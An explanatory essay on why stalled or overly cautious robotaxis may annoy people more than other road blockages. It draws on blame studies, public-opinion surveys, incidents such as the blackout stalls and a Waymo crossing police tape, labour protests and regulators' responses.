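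How much people blame an automated car for a crash depends on whether a person was also involved. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked participants to assign blame for fatal crashes in which a human and a machine shared control. When only one erred, participants blamed that one more. When both erred, participants blamed the machine less than they would have blamed a human in the same role. After Uber's crash in Tempe, prosecutors likewise charged the operator and not the company. A robotaxi has no driver to blame, so the blame falls on the company.

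### Hesitation itself

Very few studies examine how people react to slow or stopped automated cars. In the Cox survey, 27% of respondents thought a robotaxi might be too cautious and hesitant, Marketplace reported, while 61% of those who had never ridden in one disliked the absence of a driver. The 27% figure reflects expectations, so it doesn't show how many people would be angry behind a robotaxi, or for how long. Rebecca Higgins of the Eno Center for Transportation, a research body, told Marketplace that robotaxis generally do drive cautiously and hesitantly, and that she wished people would too.

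An experiment on delay could use the same design as the experiments on crashes. Researchers could show people the same five-minute blockage and vary only its cause, so that some participants see a robotaxi and others see a delivery van, a broken-down car or a bus with a driver. They would ask how annoyed people were and what the city should do about it. Varying the length of the wait would show how long a van would have to block the road to get the same reaction as a robotaxi that blocks it for one minute. Until somebody does this, claims that the public is unusually intolerant of stalled robotaxis rest on hearings, videos and anecdotes.

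### Why might a stalled robotaxi annoy people more than a van?

One possibility is that the mistake looks stupid. Everybody can see why a driver blocks a street to unload a sofa, but a car that waits at an empty junction seems to have no reason. The forecasting experiments support this a little. *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025*, a brief by Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues (2026) for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, also supports it a little. It found that malfunction was the most common concern at every level of automation. From 2019 to 2025, people became more comfortable with fully automated trains and less comfortable with robotaxis. A general dislike of machines can't explain that difference, although trains run on their own tracks and seldom get in anybody's way.

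Stalled robotaxis also annoy people because there is nobody to talk to. Joseph Augusto, a ride-hail driver stuck in heavy rain behind a Waymo during the blackout, told regulators that "there was no driver, no quick response", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*. In November 2026 a Waymo crossed police tape at a crash scene in Phoenix, and an officer had to contact the company's support staff before the car backed away, according to Fox 10 Phoenix's *Video shows Waymo car cross police tape in Phoenix*. One regular Waymo rider there told the station she would like to know who is in control. Three in four adults in Batur and Pendyala's survey want to be able to take manual control if something goes wrong, and people who have ridden want this as much as people who haven't. In a 2018 follow-up, Dietvorst and his colleagues found that people were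 more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its answers even slightly. A button that let a police officer or bus driver ask a stalled robotaxi to creep forward might therefore reduce annoyance by more than the time savings alone would.

The cars also fail together. The 1,593 long stops on the evening of the blackout led to a hearing, a regulator's inquiry and a letter from a senator. Spread over a year, they would have come to about four a day, and few people would have noticed. The clustering of failures explains the behaviour of officials better than anything else does, but no survey tests this explanation.

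The last possibility is that bystanders get nothing in return. An analysis of Pew data covering 4,631 adults found that 85% expected driverless cars to eliminate jobs. KPBS (2026) reported that about 46% expected them to widen the gap between rich and poor, and 6% to narrow it. Pew collected the answers in late 2021 (HealthDay, 2026), before most Americans had a chance to see a robotaxi. Richer people also use the cars more. In Batur and Pendyala's survey, 12.6% of adults in the richest households had ridden in one, compared with 3.4% in the poorest.

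San Francisco's poll offers some evidence for this explanation, because all the city's voters live with the same cars. Among self-described progressives, 25% were in favour and 30% against, compared with 54% and 10% among moderates. Stalls can't explain this gap unless they happen mostly in progressive neighbourhoods. Jeffrey Tumlin, the city's former transport chief, attributed the progressives' suspicion to the threat to jobs, while Brad Templeton, a self-driving car consultant, blamed mistrust of big companies or of AI. But only 12% of people in the Toronto poll named lost work for drivers as their main worry, half as many as named winter.

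### Loud but narrow?

The people who speak at hearings don't represent the whole city. At the state regulator's conference in January 2026, the criticism that Axios reported came from a gig workers' union and from ride-hail drivers, one of whom wanted the state to cap robotaxis at 5% of ride-hail vehicles. Wilkins, in *Self-Driving Taxis Poised for Vicious Backlash*, describes a later hearing on the blackout as a rallying point for labour activists, and points to rallies in Seattle, Los Angeles and New York, mostly organised by unions or drivers. These workers have a real grievance, but robotaxis would threaten their income more if they never stalled.

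Wilkins predicts a much wider revolt, partly because 70% of respondents in the 2021 Pew data thought self-driving cars were a bad idea for society or were unsure. Combining the two groups exaggerates the hostility. The same method would count 59% of San Francisco's voters as opponents, though only 18% reacted negatively. Even 18% is about 90,000 registered voters, more than enough to fill every hearing and stop many cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets.

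Regulators, at least, have tolerated delays more readily than dangerous driving. California let Cruise expand despite the fire department's reports and suspended it only after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Waymo kept its permits after both of its mass stalls, and lost freeway access only when its cars kept driving into closed lanes. The comparison is imperfect, since Cruise had also kept quiet about the dragging, and the state's passenger regulator had no power over blocked streets. Fire and transport officials, whose staff deal with the stalls, have been far less tolerant.

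People can also lose patience with delays. Mayor Lurie asked the state for tighter rules only after Waymo's second mass stall. The 39% of voters with mixed feelings could lose patience too. The Chronicle could find out by repeating its question now, after the fireworks and the freeway ban.
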